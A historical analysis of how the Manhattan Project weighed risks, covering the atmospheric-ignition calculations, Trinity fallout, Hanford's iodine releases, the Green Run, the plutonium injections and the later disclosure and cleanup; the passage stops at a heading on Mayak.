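In July 1942, before the laboratory at Los Alamos existed, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theoretical physicists in Berkeley, California. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. They discussed a possible hydrogen bomb, among other subjects. An ordinary atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei, a process called fission. A hydrogen bomb would use the heat of a fission explosion to make light nuclei fuse, which can release far more energy.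 Teller asked whether the same heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each reaction heated the surrounding air enough to cause more reactions, the burning might never stop.

Oppenheimer was worried enough to take a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, at Compton's holiday home in Michigan. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Compton recalled in his memoirs that the two men concluded they would need further experiments to confirm that the air could not burn.

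Bethe, who had worked out in the 1930s how fusion powers the sun, said in a 1982 interview quoted by Nautilus that he "didn't believe it from the first minute". He found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. He told Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he also estimated how easily two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found a reaction extremely unlikely. By Bethe's account, Teller quickly accepted this, and so did Oppenheimer when he got back from seeing Compton.

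At Los Alamos, Teller had Konopinski do a fuller calculation. The two apparently wrote a report on it in 1943, but Los Alamos did not publish the report.

The first test, Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945. Bethe told Horgan that he was completely certain the air would not burn. He worried that a component he had helped design would make the bomb fizzle. Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, which Bethe understood as a joke to relieve the tension. James Conant, a chemist and one of the project's senior administrators, saw a flash so much brighter and longer than he had expected that he first thought the atmosphere had ignited.

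| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1942 | Bethe's estimate | Theory |
| 1943 to 1945 | Calculations by Konopinski and Teller | Theory |
| July 1945 | **Trinity test** | |
| August 1946 | Los Alamos report LA-602 | Theory, with deliberately pessimistic assumptions |
| Early 1950s | Experiments at Oak Ridge | Measurements of nitrogen fusion |
| 1979 | Calculations at the Livermore weapons laboratory | More complete theory |

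Most of the evidence about the first two checks comes from what participants said decades later. In a less reassuring letter from October 1945, Teller told Fermi that Trinity had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb test would be, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. Teller wanted to build hydrogen bombs, so he had a motive to make Trinity look more dangerous. Still, his letter is hard to reconcile with Bethe's memory that the question was completely settled.

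### The energy balance

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin, a Los Alamos technician, wrote the report LA-602, which remained secret until the 1970s. They asked whether air could, at any temperature, gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. If it could not, a burning region would cool and go out.

They concentrated on nitrogen because it makes up most of the air and its nuclei are easier to break up than oxygen nuclei. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very fast. The reaction that worried the three most turns two nitrogen nuclei into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). It releases up to 17.7 million electron-volts (MeV), while burning a molecule of ordinary fuel releases only a few electron-volts.

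Next they needed to know how often the reaction would happen. Physicists express this as a cross section, the effective size of the target one nucleus presents to another. Nobody had measured the cross section for nitrogen fusion, so the three assumed it was about the actual size of the nucleus, 2 barns (2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). In effect, they assumed any two nuclei that touched would fuse. They also assumed every fusion released the full 17.7 MeV. These choices followed a policy of "exaggerating the dangers" wherever the physics was uncertain.

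The rate at which each nitrogen nucleus produces energy is then

gain = ½ × n × σ × v × Q

where n is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre, σ is the cross section, v is the average speed at which the nuclei approach each other, and Q is the energy per fusion. The half is there because each fusion uses up two nuclei. Physicists often state very high temperatures as energies, and 10 MeV corresponds to about 116 billion degrees. At that temperature, v is about 1.9 × 10⁹ centimetres per second. With n at 4 × 10¹⁹, σ at 2 × 10⁻²⁴ and Q at 17.7, the gain is about 1.3 million MeV per second for each nucleus.

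The hot region loses energy through its electrons. Fusion products collide with other nuclei and heat them, and these nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons. An electron gives off X-rays when it swerves past a nucleus. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry their energy out of the hot region.

The safety factor is the energy the air loses divided by the energy it gains. If it is above 1, the burning dies out. At low temperatures it is in the thousands, because very few nuclei collide hard enough to fuse. It falls as the air gets hotter and reaches its lowest value, about 1.6, just above 10 MeV, where the air would lose about 2.1 million MeV for every 1.3 million MeV it gained.

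A safety factor of 1.6 is a narrow margin when the risk is the end of the world. If the true cross section had been more than about 3.2 barns, and the rest of the calculation had been right, air at that temperature would have kept burning. But 2 barns was already close to the upper limit. The three physicists also found that in a large enough burning region, escaping X-rays would hit hot electrons and carry off some of their energy. This second loss, a form of Compton scattering, would raise the safety factor further.

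### How large a bomb it would take

The bomb would also have to heat a sphere of air about 57 metres in radius to around 10 MeV. Alpha particles carry away much of the energy from each fusion, and in air that hot they would travel about 57 metres before losing it. In a smaller sphere, they would escape into the cold air and take that energy with them.

That sphere contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei and 3 × 10³² electrons. At a temperature of 10 MeV, the nuclei have an average energy of 15 MeV each. The electrons are much cooler but more numerous, and together they add about half as much energy as the nuclei. The total is roughly 9.5 × 10³² MeV. Complete fission of one kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV, so the bomb would have to fission about 1,900 tonnes to supply that energy.

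The Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, of which roughly one kilogram fissioned. Even if all the energy released had heated the right air, it would have been only about a two-millionth of the energy needed to ignite the atmosphere. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought that at most 1 percent of a fission bomb's energy would heat that air, which raises the requirement to about 190,000 tonnes of fissioned plutonium. The United States made only about 100 tonnes of plutonium for weapons during the entire Cold War.

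The three also considered a different reaction, in which two nitrogen nuclei become carbon and oxygen. These heavier products stop sooner, so a sphere with a radius of only 7 metres would be large enough. Its volume is about 540 times smaller than that of the sphere in the first calculation. Heating it would take the energy of about 3.5 tonnes of completely fissioned material, or roughly 70 megatons of TNT, which is not far above the yield of the largest hydrogen bomb ever tested. For very large bombs, the size of the sphere is therefore a weaker protection than the first calculation suggests, and safety depends more on the energy balance. That balance is more favourable to safety for this reaction because it releases less energy.

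LA-602 ends less confidently than it begins. It mentions a "distant possibility" that the atmosphere might burn in some more complicated way, and warns that even if the burning stopped within a few hundred metres, the shock and radioactive contamination might be catastrophic worldwide. It calls further work highly desirable because the argument is complex and has little experimental support.

### The three-in-a-million threshold

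Many accounts of the episode claim that Compton would accept up to a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage, in which Buck says Compton told her that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that calculations put it slightly lower.

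There are good reasons to doubt Buck's account. She was writing 14 years after Trinity and had no scientific training. Nautilus notes that many quotations in her article repeat Compton's 1956 memoirs almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview really took place. Bethe thought she had completely misunderstood Compton. Horgan's retelling also changes the number to one in three million, which would make the threshold nine times stricter.

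The known calculations could not have produced a probability that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. LA-602 gives a safety factor of 1.6, which is a ratio of energy loss to energy gain. To turn that ratio into a probability, somebody would have had to estimate the chance that the physicists had made a serious mistake, and there is no record that anyone did.

Bethe went further in 1976, writing that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He was right about the air, but before the test the physicists had to decide how confident they could be that it was impossible, which was a matter of probability. Wiescher and Langanke argue that nobody could rule out ignition without measurements of how readily nitrogen fuses. In an interview for Web of Stories, Teller described the early assurance as "one in a million", which later work had improved to one in many trillions.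 He was speaking loosely and long afterwards, so his remark doesn't confirm Buck's story, but it does suggest that not everyone who had done the work shared Bethe's absolute certainty.

If Compton did set the threshold, it was a strange one. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing all of them means about 7,000 expected deaths. A wartime official might have accepted that number for a weapon that could end the war, but it leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Nearly all the people at risk also had no say and didn't know that anyone was considering the risk.

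### Later checks

In March 1946, the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to warn Bethe about an underwater atomic test that the United States was planning. Bridgman was an expert on high pressure and admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought the argument for running even a slight risk of catastrophe looked very weak. He mainly feared that the public would turn against science if it learned that the safety case had been flimsy. His letter reached General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. There is no clear sign that it changed anything, though it may have prompted LA-602, which followed five months later.

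That same month, Bethe published a short article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on whether air or water could explode. Readers could learn a leading physicist's opinion within a year of Trinity, but they could not see the report's calculations until the 1970s.

In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge measured how readily nitrogen and other nuclei fuse, using an accelerator it had built for the purpose, a machine that fires nuclei at a target. Wiescher and Langanke report that, for security reasons, Alexander Zucker and the other young physicists who did the work were not directly told what the measurements were for. The experiments showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the figure of 2 barns in LA-602 implied. A real explosion also heats air to only a few million degrees, and at that temperature nitrogen nuclei move too slowly to fuse often.

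Zucker's group didn't know the purpose of their work, so they couldn't lean towards whichever answer their employer hoped for. But they also couldn't suggest that a different reaction might be more worrying, as a good reviewer would.

In 1979, two physicists at Livermore calculated what it would take for a planet's air or oceans to explode, and concluded that the Earth's could not under any circumstances. The oceans would need about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they have, and a bomb of 20 million megatons to set it off. These results confirm the Los Alamos physicists' conclusion that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but they don't show how well justified it was in July 1945, because nobody had them then.

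### Ord's criticism

Ord gives the physicists credit for taking the danger seriously and using some of their best people to check it. He thinks other teams would have dismissed it. But he objects that secrecy prevented outside review, so the calculation got less scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper. The physicists also believed that the bomb would greatly help their country, which gave them a reason to want a reassuring answer. Ord doubts that one nation, let alone a handful of its scientists, had the right to decide for everyone else that the checking was good enough.

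The list of people involved partly supports him. Teller was the keenest advocate of the hydrogen bomb. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* describes how Konopinski suggested at the Berkeley meeting that tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen, might be a better fuel for it. So two of the three people who wrote LA-602 had helped develop the idea of a weapon that a worse result might have ruled out. But Teller had also been the first to raise the alarm, and Bethe, who found the hydrogen bomb "a terrible thing", dismissed the danger fastest. Their interests therefore don't explain their conclusions very well.

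Compton would have been a useful second reader because he was a leading expert on how light scatters off electrons, the process that provided the extra margin in LA-602. He had also treated the danger more seriously than any other official in 1942. But if Bethe remembered correctly, Compton never saw the calculations that were supposed to settle the question, neither Bethe's own nor Konopinski's better ones, and he went on worrying about it after the war.

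Ellsberg found no evidence that the scientists told civilian leaders about the danger before Trinity. Hitler, however, had heard a version of it. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction might continue without limit and getting no definite answer. Hitler was not pleased to hear that he might turn the earth into a star, though he also joked about it. The episode shows only that a head of government could learn of such a worry in wartime, even in a badly confused form. It is not an example of a government stopping a dangerous project, because Germany gave up on a bomb for practical reasons.

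Ord suggests two precautions that would not have required telling anyone outside the project. A "red team" could have made the strongest case against going ahead, and a second group of physicists could have studied the problem separately to see whether they reached the same reasons for thinking it safe. Either would have taken a few people away from other work for some weeks or months. Because the project could have done both in secret, secrecy alone doesn't explain why the calculation got so little independent checking.

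### What Castle Bravo says about the calculation

Ord looks at Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific in 1954, to judge how far such calculations could be trusted. Los Alamos scientists expected the bomb to release as much energy as about 5 megatons of TNT. It released about three times that, more than 1,000 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb.

The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The scientists expected lithium-6 to contribute to the explosion and assumed that lithium-7 would do almost nothing. But fast neutrons from the explosion split the lithium-7 and produced tritium, which fuses easily. By Ord's account, the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6.

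The unexpectedly large explosion spread fallout over a much wider area. White ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, about 80 miles away in waters that were supposed to be safe (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2015). All 23 crew members had radiation sickness when they reached port two weeks later, and the radio operator died.

Ord argues that the Bravo scientists spent longer on their calculation and knew more about fusion than the physicists of 1942 to 1945, yet still made a serious mistake. He thinks the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation should have been below 1 percent because the danger was to all of humanity, and given the Bravo mistake, he is not sure it was.

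A threefold error like Bravo's would have wiped out a safety factor of 1.6, but that factor applies only at temperatures that no bomb could produce in enough air. Trinity fell short of the necessary energy by a factor of around two million, and at its actual temperatures the losses were overwhelmingly larger than the gains. A threefold error would not have changed either conclusion. The Bravo figure was also a best estimate, which could turn out too high or too low, whereas the ignition figure was an attempt at an upper limit.

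Ord's comparison is more useful for showing the kind of mistake that was possible than its size. The Bravo scientists left out a reaction that turned out to matter, and exaggerating the numbers in a calculation doesn't protect against a missing reaction. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did look for missing reactions. They considered hydrogen from steam over the oceans, the rarer form of nitrogen, and the possibility that the products of one fusion would cause another, and decided that none of these could add much. But by leaving open a "distant possibility" of a more complicated kind of burning, they admitted that their search might have been incomplete.

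In 1942 the physicists thought that an atomic bomb would easily ignite liquid deuterium. Bethe told Horgan that when they later tried to cause fusion on purpose, they found it very difficult, even though deuterium fuses far more readily than nitrogen. Their early mistakes about fusion had therefore made the danger of igniting the atmosphere look larger than it was.

We also can't tell from one famous error how often such calculations fail. To estimate that, Ord would need to count the predictions that Los Alamos got right too. Bravo is a good reason to distrust a small group's claim that something is "simply impossible", but a weaker reason to think that Trinity was a gamble, because the Trinity team could calculate a large safety margin from known physics. An AGI project might not be able to calculate its margin at all.

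### Smaller risks at the same laboratory

Los Alamos was less careful with its own staff. On August 21, 1945, a week after Japan announced its surrender, the physicist Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around a ball of plutonium. The bricks reflected neutrons back into the plutonium, and he wanted to find out how many would bring it close to a self-sustaining chain reaction. He was working at night, with only a guard nearby, when he dropped a brick onto the assembly. This started a self-sustaining reaction, and the radiation killed him 25 days later.

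The laboratory tightened its rules, for example by requiring a second person to be present, but physicists still brought the pieces together by hand. On May 21, 1946, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same ball of plutonium. He was holding two half-shells of beryllium apart with a screwdriver, without the spacers that would have stopped them from closing. The screwdriver slipped, and Slotin died nine days later. The others in the room received smaller doses of radiation. Fermi had reportedly warned him that he would be dead within a year if he kept working that way. Los Alamos stopped doing such work by hand and began operating the equipment remotely only after this second death.

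These men understood the danger better than almost anyone, so nobody had hidden it from them. Both accidents also happened after the fighting had stopped, when taking a few weeks to build remote controls would not have changed the outcome of the war. Wartime habits and bravado may have contributed.

The people living around the Trinity site knew none of this. Before the test, two Los Alamos scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, had predicted that radioactive dust would fall over a wide area. The Army sent out teams to measure radiation and had trucks ready for an evacuation. But it did not warn or move residents, and afterwards it told newspapers that an ammunition store had blown up. Five days after the test, the project's chief medical officer, Stafford Warren, told Groves that the dust had been a very serious hazard and recommended that any similar test be held where nobody lived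 within about 150 miles.

*Spread of Radioactive Contamination from a Tower-Burst Atomic Bomb*, a Los Alamos report (Reines, 1947), explains that the explosion's updraft sucked dirt into the radioactive cloud. Radioactive material condensed on the dirt, and these heavy particles fell much sooner than fine ones, which can stay in the air for days, long enough for the wind to spread them thinly. Reines called the results at Trinity "a cause for alarm".

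Reines estimated from rough measurements that the dose 120 miles downwind was between 5 and 10 roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure) over two weeks. The report's acceptable daily dose was 0.1 roentgens, or 1.4 over two weeks, so people at that distance could have received about four to seven times the acceptable amount without knowing it. Such a dose would have slightly raised their risk of cancer without making them ill at once. Congress did not include people near Trinity in its compensation program for fallout exposure until 2025.

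Secrecy explains why the Army did not warn anyone, since a warning would have revealed that it was testing an unusual weapon. It doesn't explain why, as Reines notes, nobody at Trinity tried to keep the dust down. He suggests paving the ground near the tower, covering it with heavy timbers, and vacuuming up loose dirt before a test. None of this would have revealed anything to the neighbours, and it would have cost little compared with the rest of the project.

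The ignition calculation occupied a few theorists, delayed nothing as far as anyone knows, and gave the answer the project needed. The physicists would also have died with everyone else if the atmosphere had burned, whereas the fallout landed mostly on ranchers and small towns. The episode is therefore poor evidence of what the program would have done if the calculation had shown a serious risk, or if a proper check had meant postponing the test.

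## Radioactive releases at Hanford

The simplest way to protect people living near Hanford was to store used reactor fuel for a while before processing it. Unlike the ignition calculation, this precaution would have delayed the project by weeks or months.

### How the plant made plutonium

Hanford's reactors were stacks of graphite with aluminium tubes running through them. Workers filled the tubes with uranium slugs in aluminium cans. Neutrons from the chain reaction turned a little of the uranium into plutonium, but the splitting uranium atoms also left highly radioactive fragments, called fission products, in the slugs. Workers pushed the slugs out and left them under water to cool. Remote-controlled equipment in a separation plant dissolved the cans in sodium hydroxide and the uranium in nitric acid, and extracted the plutonium from the solution.

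Eight of Hanford's nine reactors took cooling water from the Columbia River, passed it through the core once, and returned it to the river after a short wait. Neutrons made minerals in the water radioactive. By 1959 the reactors were discharging 13,300 curies a day, according to EBSCO's reference article on Hanford. (A curie is 37 billion atomic decays per second.) A contractor's report in 1946 showed that fish were six to thirty times as radioactive as the water, although Hanford's biologists had expected the river to dilute the contamination.

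Dissolving the fuel produced two more kinds of waste. Radioactive iodine-131 bubbled out as a gas and went up a tall stack. The other fission products stayed in the liquid. Hanford put the most radioactive liquid into underground tanks, whereas Mayak at first poured such waste into a small river. Hanford also let hundreds of billions of gallons of less radioactive liquid soak into the ground.

The National Academies' *Hanford Site History* attributes more than 90 percent of the public's radiation dose from Hanford to iodine.

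### From the stack to a child's thyroid

The wind carried the iodine over farmland, where it settled on pasture. A cow grazes a large area every day and passes some of the iodine into her milk. The thyroid gland needs iodine to make hormones, and it absorbs radioactive iodine as readily as ordinary iodine. A child's thyroid is smaller than an adult's, so the same amount of iodine-131 does more damage to it.

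Children up to five years old in Adams, Benton and Franklin counties received the highest doses, according to *More About the Hanford I-131 Releases* by ATSDR, the federal agency that studies exposure to toxic substances. Children who drank fresh milk from a family cow received higher doses than those who drank milk from a shop, which was usually older and came from more distant farms.

Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so half of any amount decays in that time. The fraction left after t days is

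fraction left = (½)^(t/8)

A quarter of the iodine remains after 16 days, and about 0.04 percent after 90 days. Operators could therefore prevent nearly all of the iodine release by waiting three months before dissolving the fuel.

### The peak of 1945

Nobody measured most of the releases well at the time. In 1987 the Department of Energy commissioned the Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction project to estimate them, under the direction of an independent panel. Heeb (1993), in *Iodine-131 Releases from the Hanford Site, 1944 through 1947*, used reactor logs to calculate how much iodine each batch of fuel contained, and plant records to determine how long the fuel cooled before workers dissolved it. Heeb then ran the calculation 100 times, varying the assumptions where the records were unclear.

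In an earlier phase of the project, the estimate for the four-year total was 406,000 curies. It rose to 685,000 after researchers found forgotten plant records in storage. The last row of the table is the difference between that figure and the 740,000 curies that ATSDR reports as the project's total through 1972.

| Period | Iodine-131 released (curies) | Lowest and highest of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
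| December 1944 | 2,100 | 1,400 to 3,200 |
| 1945 | 555,000 | 499,000 to 628,000 |
| 1946 | 96,000 | 87,000 to 109,000 |
| 1947 | 32,000 | 29,000 to 36,000 |
| 1948 to 1972 | about 55,000 | |

Haste was the main cause of the peak in releases. In the first few years, Hanford processed fuel after only a few days of cooling because plutonium was urgently needed, according to the National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions* on the dose project. The stacks had no equipment to remove iodine until 1948.

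But the war explains only part of the total. By Heeb's monthly estimates, about 60 percent of the iodine released through 1947 went up the stacks after August 1945, by which time Japan had surrendered and a delay could no longer have affected the war. The highest monthly release was in October 1945, at about 92,000 curies, and September's was nearly as high.

Longer cooling would also have caused mostly a one-time delay. If a plant stores every batch for two extra months, its first plutonium arrives two months late, but after that it can produce plutonium at the same rate as before, provided it has enough uranium and storage space. A two-month delay in the spring of 1945 would have pushed the Trinity test back to September, but the same delay that autumn would have done the country very little harm.

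Hanford's emissions then fell quickly, from about 62,000 curies in December 1945 to 7,400 in December 1946 and 261 in December 1947. Longer cooling seems to have caused most of the drop, since it came before Hanford installed its first filters and scrubbers, though the shutdown of one of the three reactors in March 1946 also helped.

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the Army in 1947, then reviewed safety at Hanford. Its advisers concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate", according to the 1995 report of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton set up to investigate this history. In 1948 the head of a working group on stack gases wrote that no limit above zero was satisfactory for the time being, because so little was known about the risk. By 1949, daily iodine emissions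 had fallen to a thousandth of their wartime highs.

Precautions improved even though Hanford stayed secret, the state still owned it, and the public knew nothing about the iodine and so could not demand improvements. This is some evidence that haste explains the iodine releases, but health staff were also learning more about the danger and engineers were developing better scrubbers. Outside review does not explain the improvement, because the commission both made the plutonium and judged whether making it was safe.

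### What Hanford did to protect people

The Army chose Hanford partly for safety. It had first planned to make plutonium at Oak Ridge, but a large reactor accident there could have endangered nearby Knoxville. Hanford was dry, thinly populated country with plenty of cold water, and its isolation also helped with secrecy. The Army evicted the farmers and the Wanapum people who lived there.

DuPont built with large margins. Physicists in Chicago had designed a reactor with about 1,500 tubes, and some of them resented the time DuPont spent adding another 500 or so. Soon after the first reactor started, it shut down because a fission product called xenon-135 was absorbing too many neutrons. Loading the extra tubes with uranium solved the problem. DuPont's caution ended up saving time, so it is a poor example of choosing safety over speed, but it does show that a hurried project could accept an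 expensive precaution before anyone could demonstrate its benefit.

Hanford also had a radiation safety division, led by Herbert Parker. Workers carried film badges and pocket meters that recorded their exposure. The division told operators to dissolve fuel only when the weather would carry the gas away from the ground nearby. A secret research program studied the effects on salmon in the Columbia River.

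Officials were less willing to take precautions that would have alerted the public. During the war, DuPont proposed a practice evacuation. General Groves refused because he thought it would cause "a complete breakdown in the security of the project" (quoted in ACHRE).

In 1946, health staff wanted to know whether farm animals were absorbing radioactive iodine. The Hanford biologist Karl Herde toured local farms with two security agents, who introduced him as Dr. George Herd of the Department of Agriculture. Herde pretended to be testing a device that measured an animal's vigor, and held a radiation probe to the animals' throats while the agents distracted the farmers. He later recalled that news of an iodine problem would have had a "tremendous public relations impact".

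In 1945 nobody at Hanford knew that milk was the main way radioactive iodine reached people, so the managers can't be blamed for failing to warn parents about it. But they did suspect that iodine was getting into livestock, sent a man to check, and deceived the farmers who owned the animals.

Officials also had a real security reason for some of this silence. In 1948 the Defense Department objected to a pamphlet describing how Hanford reduced its emissions, because the Soviet Union might use the same methods to hide its plants. In 1954 Parker warned that Hanford might have to close parts of the Columbia to fishing. Officials worried about the public's reaction and feared that an enemy could use contamination figures to work out how much plutonium Hanford was making. They published no numbers and gave no public warning about the fish until many years later.

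### The Green Run

The clearest case of deliberate risk came in peacetime. In September 1949, American aircraft detected the first Soviet bomb test, and the Air Force wanted to know how much plutonium the Soviet Union was making. Plutonium plants leak radioactive gas, so the Air Force hoped to find them and estimate their output by sampling the air.

The Air Force had already practised detecting radioactive gas from American plants. On flights over Oak Ridge, its instruments picked up the gas as far as fifteen miles away, but at Hanford they detected nothing beyond two miles because the plant's emission controls were working too well for the experiment. In October 1949 the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and General Electric, which had replaced DuPont as Hanford's operator, agreed to release more gas from Hanford.

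In the early hours of December 3, workers dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, when 90 to 100 days was common. Engineers called such fresh fuel "green", which gave the experiment its name. The workers also left off the scrubbers that normally removed about 90 percent of the iodine. The shorter cooling left about 600 times as much iodine in the fuel as 90 days would have, and without the scrubbers ten times as much of it escaped, so the fuel gave off roughly 6,000 times as much iodine as it would have under normal practice. The stack released about 8,000 curies, almost certainly more than on any other day in Hanford's history.

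The plan required weather that would keep the plume off the ground until it had thinned out. The weather did not meet this requirement, but Jack Healy, a member of Hanford's radiation safety staff, decided to go ahead. He later said he remembered no pressure from the Air Force. The plume stayed over the area for several days. Readings on vegetation reached 400 times Hanford's limit for permanent concentrations, and readings in animal thyroids reached about 80 times the permanent limit.

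Parker judged the risk to personnel "negligible", but wrote that his staff would resist repeating the release. Healy thought Parker would have objected strongly beforehand if he had known that people could be exposed through milk. ACHRE found that the effects on public health were quite limited, and that this was partly luck, since the planners could not have allowed for a route of exposure they didn't know about.

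The experiment produced few results to justify its risk. Fallout contaminated the measuring equipment, so technicians struggled to distinguish radioactivity in the air from contamination on their instruments. Aircraft tracked the gas for more than 100 miles, but the Air Force's classified histories of atomic intelligence never mention the Green Run, and a 1952 report on ways to detect plutonium plants relied on Hanford's routine surveys instead.

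A kind of race pressure motivated the Green Run, but its planners had time to wait for better weather. ACHRE accepted that the purpose had to stay secret, but pointed out that officials can hide the purpose of a dangerous activity without hiding the danger. Officials often gave the public notice of bomb tests, for example, without revealing the bombs' design. The committee said it could not judge whether a vague warning to farmers would have revealed the Green Run.

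### The plutonium injections

Hanford and Los Alamos needed a way to tell how much plutonium a worker had absorbed. Doctors could measure plutonium in urine, but they didn't know what fraction of the plutonium in the body this was. To find out, doctors working with the Manhattan Project and then the Atomic Energy Commission injected 18 patients with plutonium between April 1945 and July 1947, at hospitals in Oak Ridge, Rochester, Chicago and San Francisco.

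The first patient was Ebb Cade, a construction worker who was in hospital at Oak Ridge with broken bones after a car accident. The doctors chose most of the others because they expected them to die soon, but some diagnoses were wrong. Doctors thought Albert Stevens, a house painter in San Francisco, had stomach cancer, but he had an ulcer and lived for another 20 years.

None of the patients could benefit medically, and the 1995 investigation found almost no evidence that anyone had told them what they were receiving. During the war, even the word "plutonium" was secret. Investigators have not found evidence that the injections killed anyone, but the doctors could not have been sure beforehand that they wouldn't.

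The experiment was reckless, though it was meant to make plutonium work safer, and the people who benefited were the program's own employees. The secrecy outlasted any military need for it. Researchers who followed up surviving patients in the 1970s still did not tell them the truth. Mark Goodman, who studied the government's deliberate releases for the advisory committee, writes that the Atomic Energy Commission's insurance branch gained a formal role in deciding what to declassify, to protect the agency and its officials from lawsuits.

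### Did the iodine make people ill?

Congress ordered a study of this question in 1988, and the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle carried it out. The *Hanford Thyroid Disease Study Final Report* (Davis, Kopecky et al., 2002) describes how researchers used birth records to select 5,199 people born between 1940 and 1946 in seven Washington counties, some of which had received heavy fallout and others very little. About half a century later, the researchers traced 94 percent of these people and examined 3,440 living participants for whom they had adequate information.

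Each participant had an ultrasound scan, blood tests and separate examinations by two doctors. Interviewers asked mothers or other relatives where the child had lived and how much milk the child drank. The researchers entered the answers into the dose project's computer models to estimate doses for 3,191 people. The average dose to the thyroid was 0.174 gray (a gray is the standard unit of absorbed radiation), and the highest was close to 3 grays.

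If the iodine had caused disease, disease should have been more common among people with higher doses. Davis and colleagues tested 14 outcomes, including cancer, benign nodules and an underactive thyroid, and found no statistically significant relationship with dose for any of them. Many participants had thyroid problems, including nearly 8 percent with an underactive thyroid, but the rates resembled those in other populations.

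For thyroid cancer, the best estimate was that each gray of radiation added 0.2 percentage points to a person's chance of having had the disease, with a confidence interval from just below zero to 1.7 points. At the average dose of the 3,191 participants, the best estimate implies about one extra cancer among them, and the upper limit about nine. They were only a fraction of the people exposed, so even a small effect could mean more cases across the region than among the participants alone.

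The dispute was about the study's power, its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. A draft released in 1999 claimed power above 90 percent for many outcomes. The National Academies' *Review of the HTDS Draft Final Report*, which the government had requested, called the fieldwork excellent but judged the power overestimated, "perhaps substantially". For 38 percent of participants, no relative was available to interview, and the relatives who were interviewed had to recall a child's milk consumption from 40 or 50 years earlier. The resulting errors blur the difference between high and low doses and can hide a real effect. Disease rates also tended to be higher in the counties with less fallout, perhaps for unrelated reasons, and this could have masked an effect.

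The reviewers also calculated that the researchers' own assumptions implied 19 thyroid cancers without any radiation and 34 with it. The study found 20, which suggests radiation had no effect, but the reviewers would not rely on this result because there were so few cases and the doses were so uncertain. They concluded that the study ruled out large effects but not small ones.

Local people also complained that they first heard the results through a leak to the *New York Times*, and a letter described by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation accused the researchers of presenting the study as conclusive proof of no harm. In the final version, Davis and colleagues added confidence intervals and ran simulations, from which they found that uncertainty about the doses reduced the study's statistical power only modestly. They also wrote that the results did not definitively rule out an effect.

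Hanford's managers exposed thousands of children to a substance they knew was dangerous, but researchers have not shown that it caused a detectable increase in disease. The record is much stronger evidence of how much risk the managers accepted than of how many people they harmed. Secrecy caused some of this uncertainty. If officials had told families in 1945, doctors could have measured children's thyroids directly, and researchers would not have had to rely on elderly mothers' memories of the milk their children drank.

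### Disclosure and the tanks

Local journalists and campaigners pressed for Hanford's records in the 1980s. In 1986 the Department of Energy began making tens of thousands of pages public, revealing the iodine releases about 41 years after the worst of them. According to the *HTDS Guide* from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a panel of independent scientists then read the documents and recommended the dose project and work on a thyroid study.

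In October 1986 a House subcommittee published a staff report on three decades of radiation experiments, including the plutonium injections (press release, *Markey Releases Report on Three Decades of Radiation Experiments on U.S. Citizens*, 1986). In December 1993, congressional auditors described 12 other deliberate radioactive releases at sites in three states. The public had not known about any of them, according to the physicians' organization IPPNW (2023).

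Residents could finally sue, and several thousand did. In 2005 a federal jury awarded more than $500,000 to two people with thyroid cancer after deciding that Hanford's iodine had probably caused it. A jury deciding one person's case applies a different standard from an epidemiologist looking for a pattern among thousands, so the verdict doesn't contradict the study. The government had promised to cover its contractors' liabilities, so taxpayers paid instead of DuPont and General Electric.

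Disclosure changed how Hanford handled its liquid waste more than it changed the iodine releases, which Hanford had largely controlled by 1949. Storing the waste in tanks was a reasonable way to postpone a hard problem during the war, but Hanford kept postponing it through four decades of Cold War production. It built 149 tanks with a single steel wall, and as many as 67 may have leaked, losing about a million gallons in total. In 1973 one tank leaked 115,000 gallons over about seven weeks before operators stopped it. The Department of Energy did not sign a cleanup agreement giving the state of Washington and the Environmental Protection Agency power to enforce deadlines until 1989.

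Hanford's 177 tanks still hold about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste. In October 2025, after more than 20 years of construction and repeated delays, a plant at the site began turning some of the less radioactive waste into glass for burial. The facility for the most radioactive waste is not finished. In 2025 the Department of Energy estimated that the rest of Hanford's cleanup would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion. The lower figure is roughly ten times the cost of the whole Manhattan Project in today's money.

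## Mayak and the Kyshtym explosion

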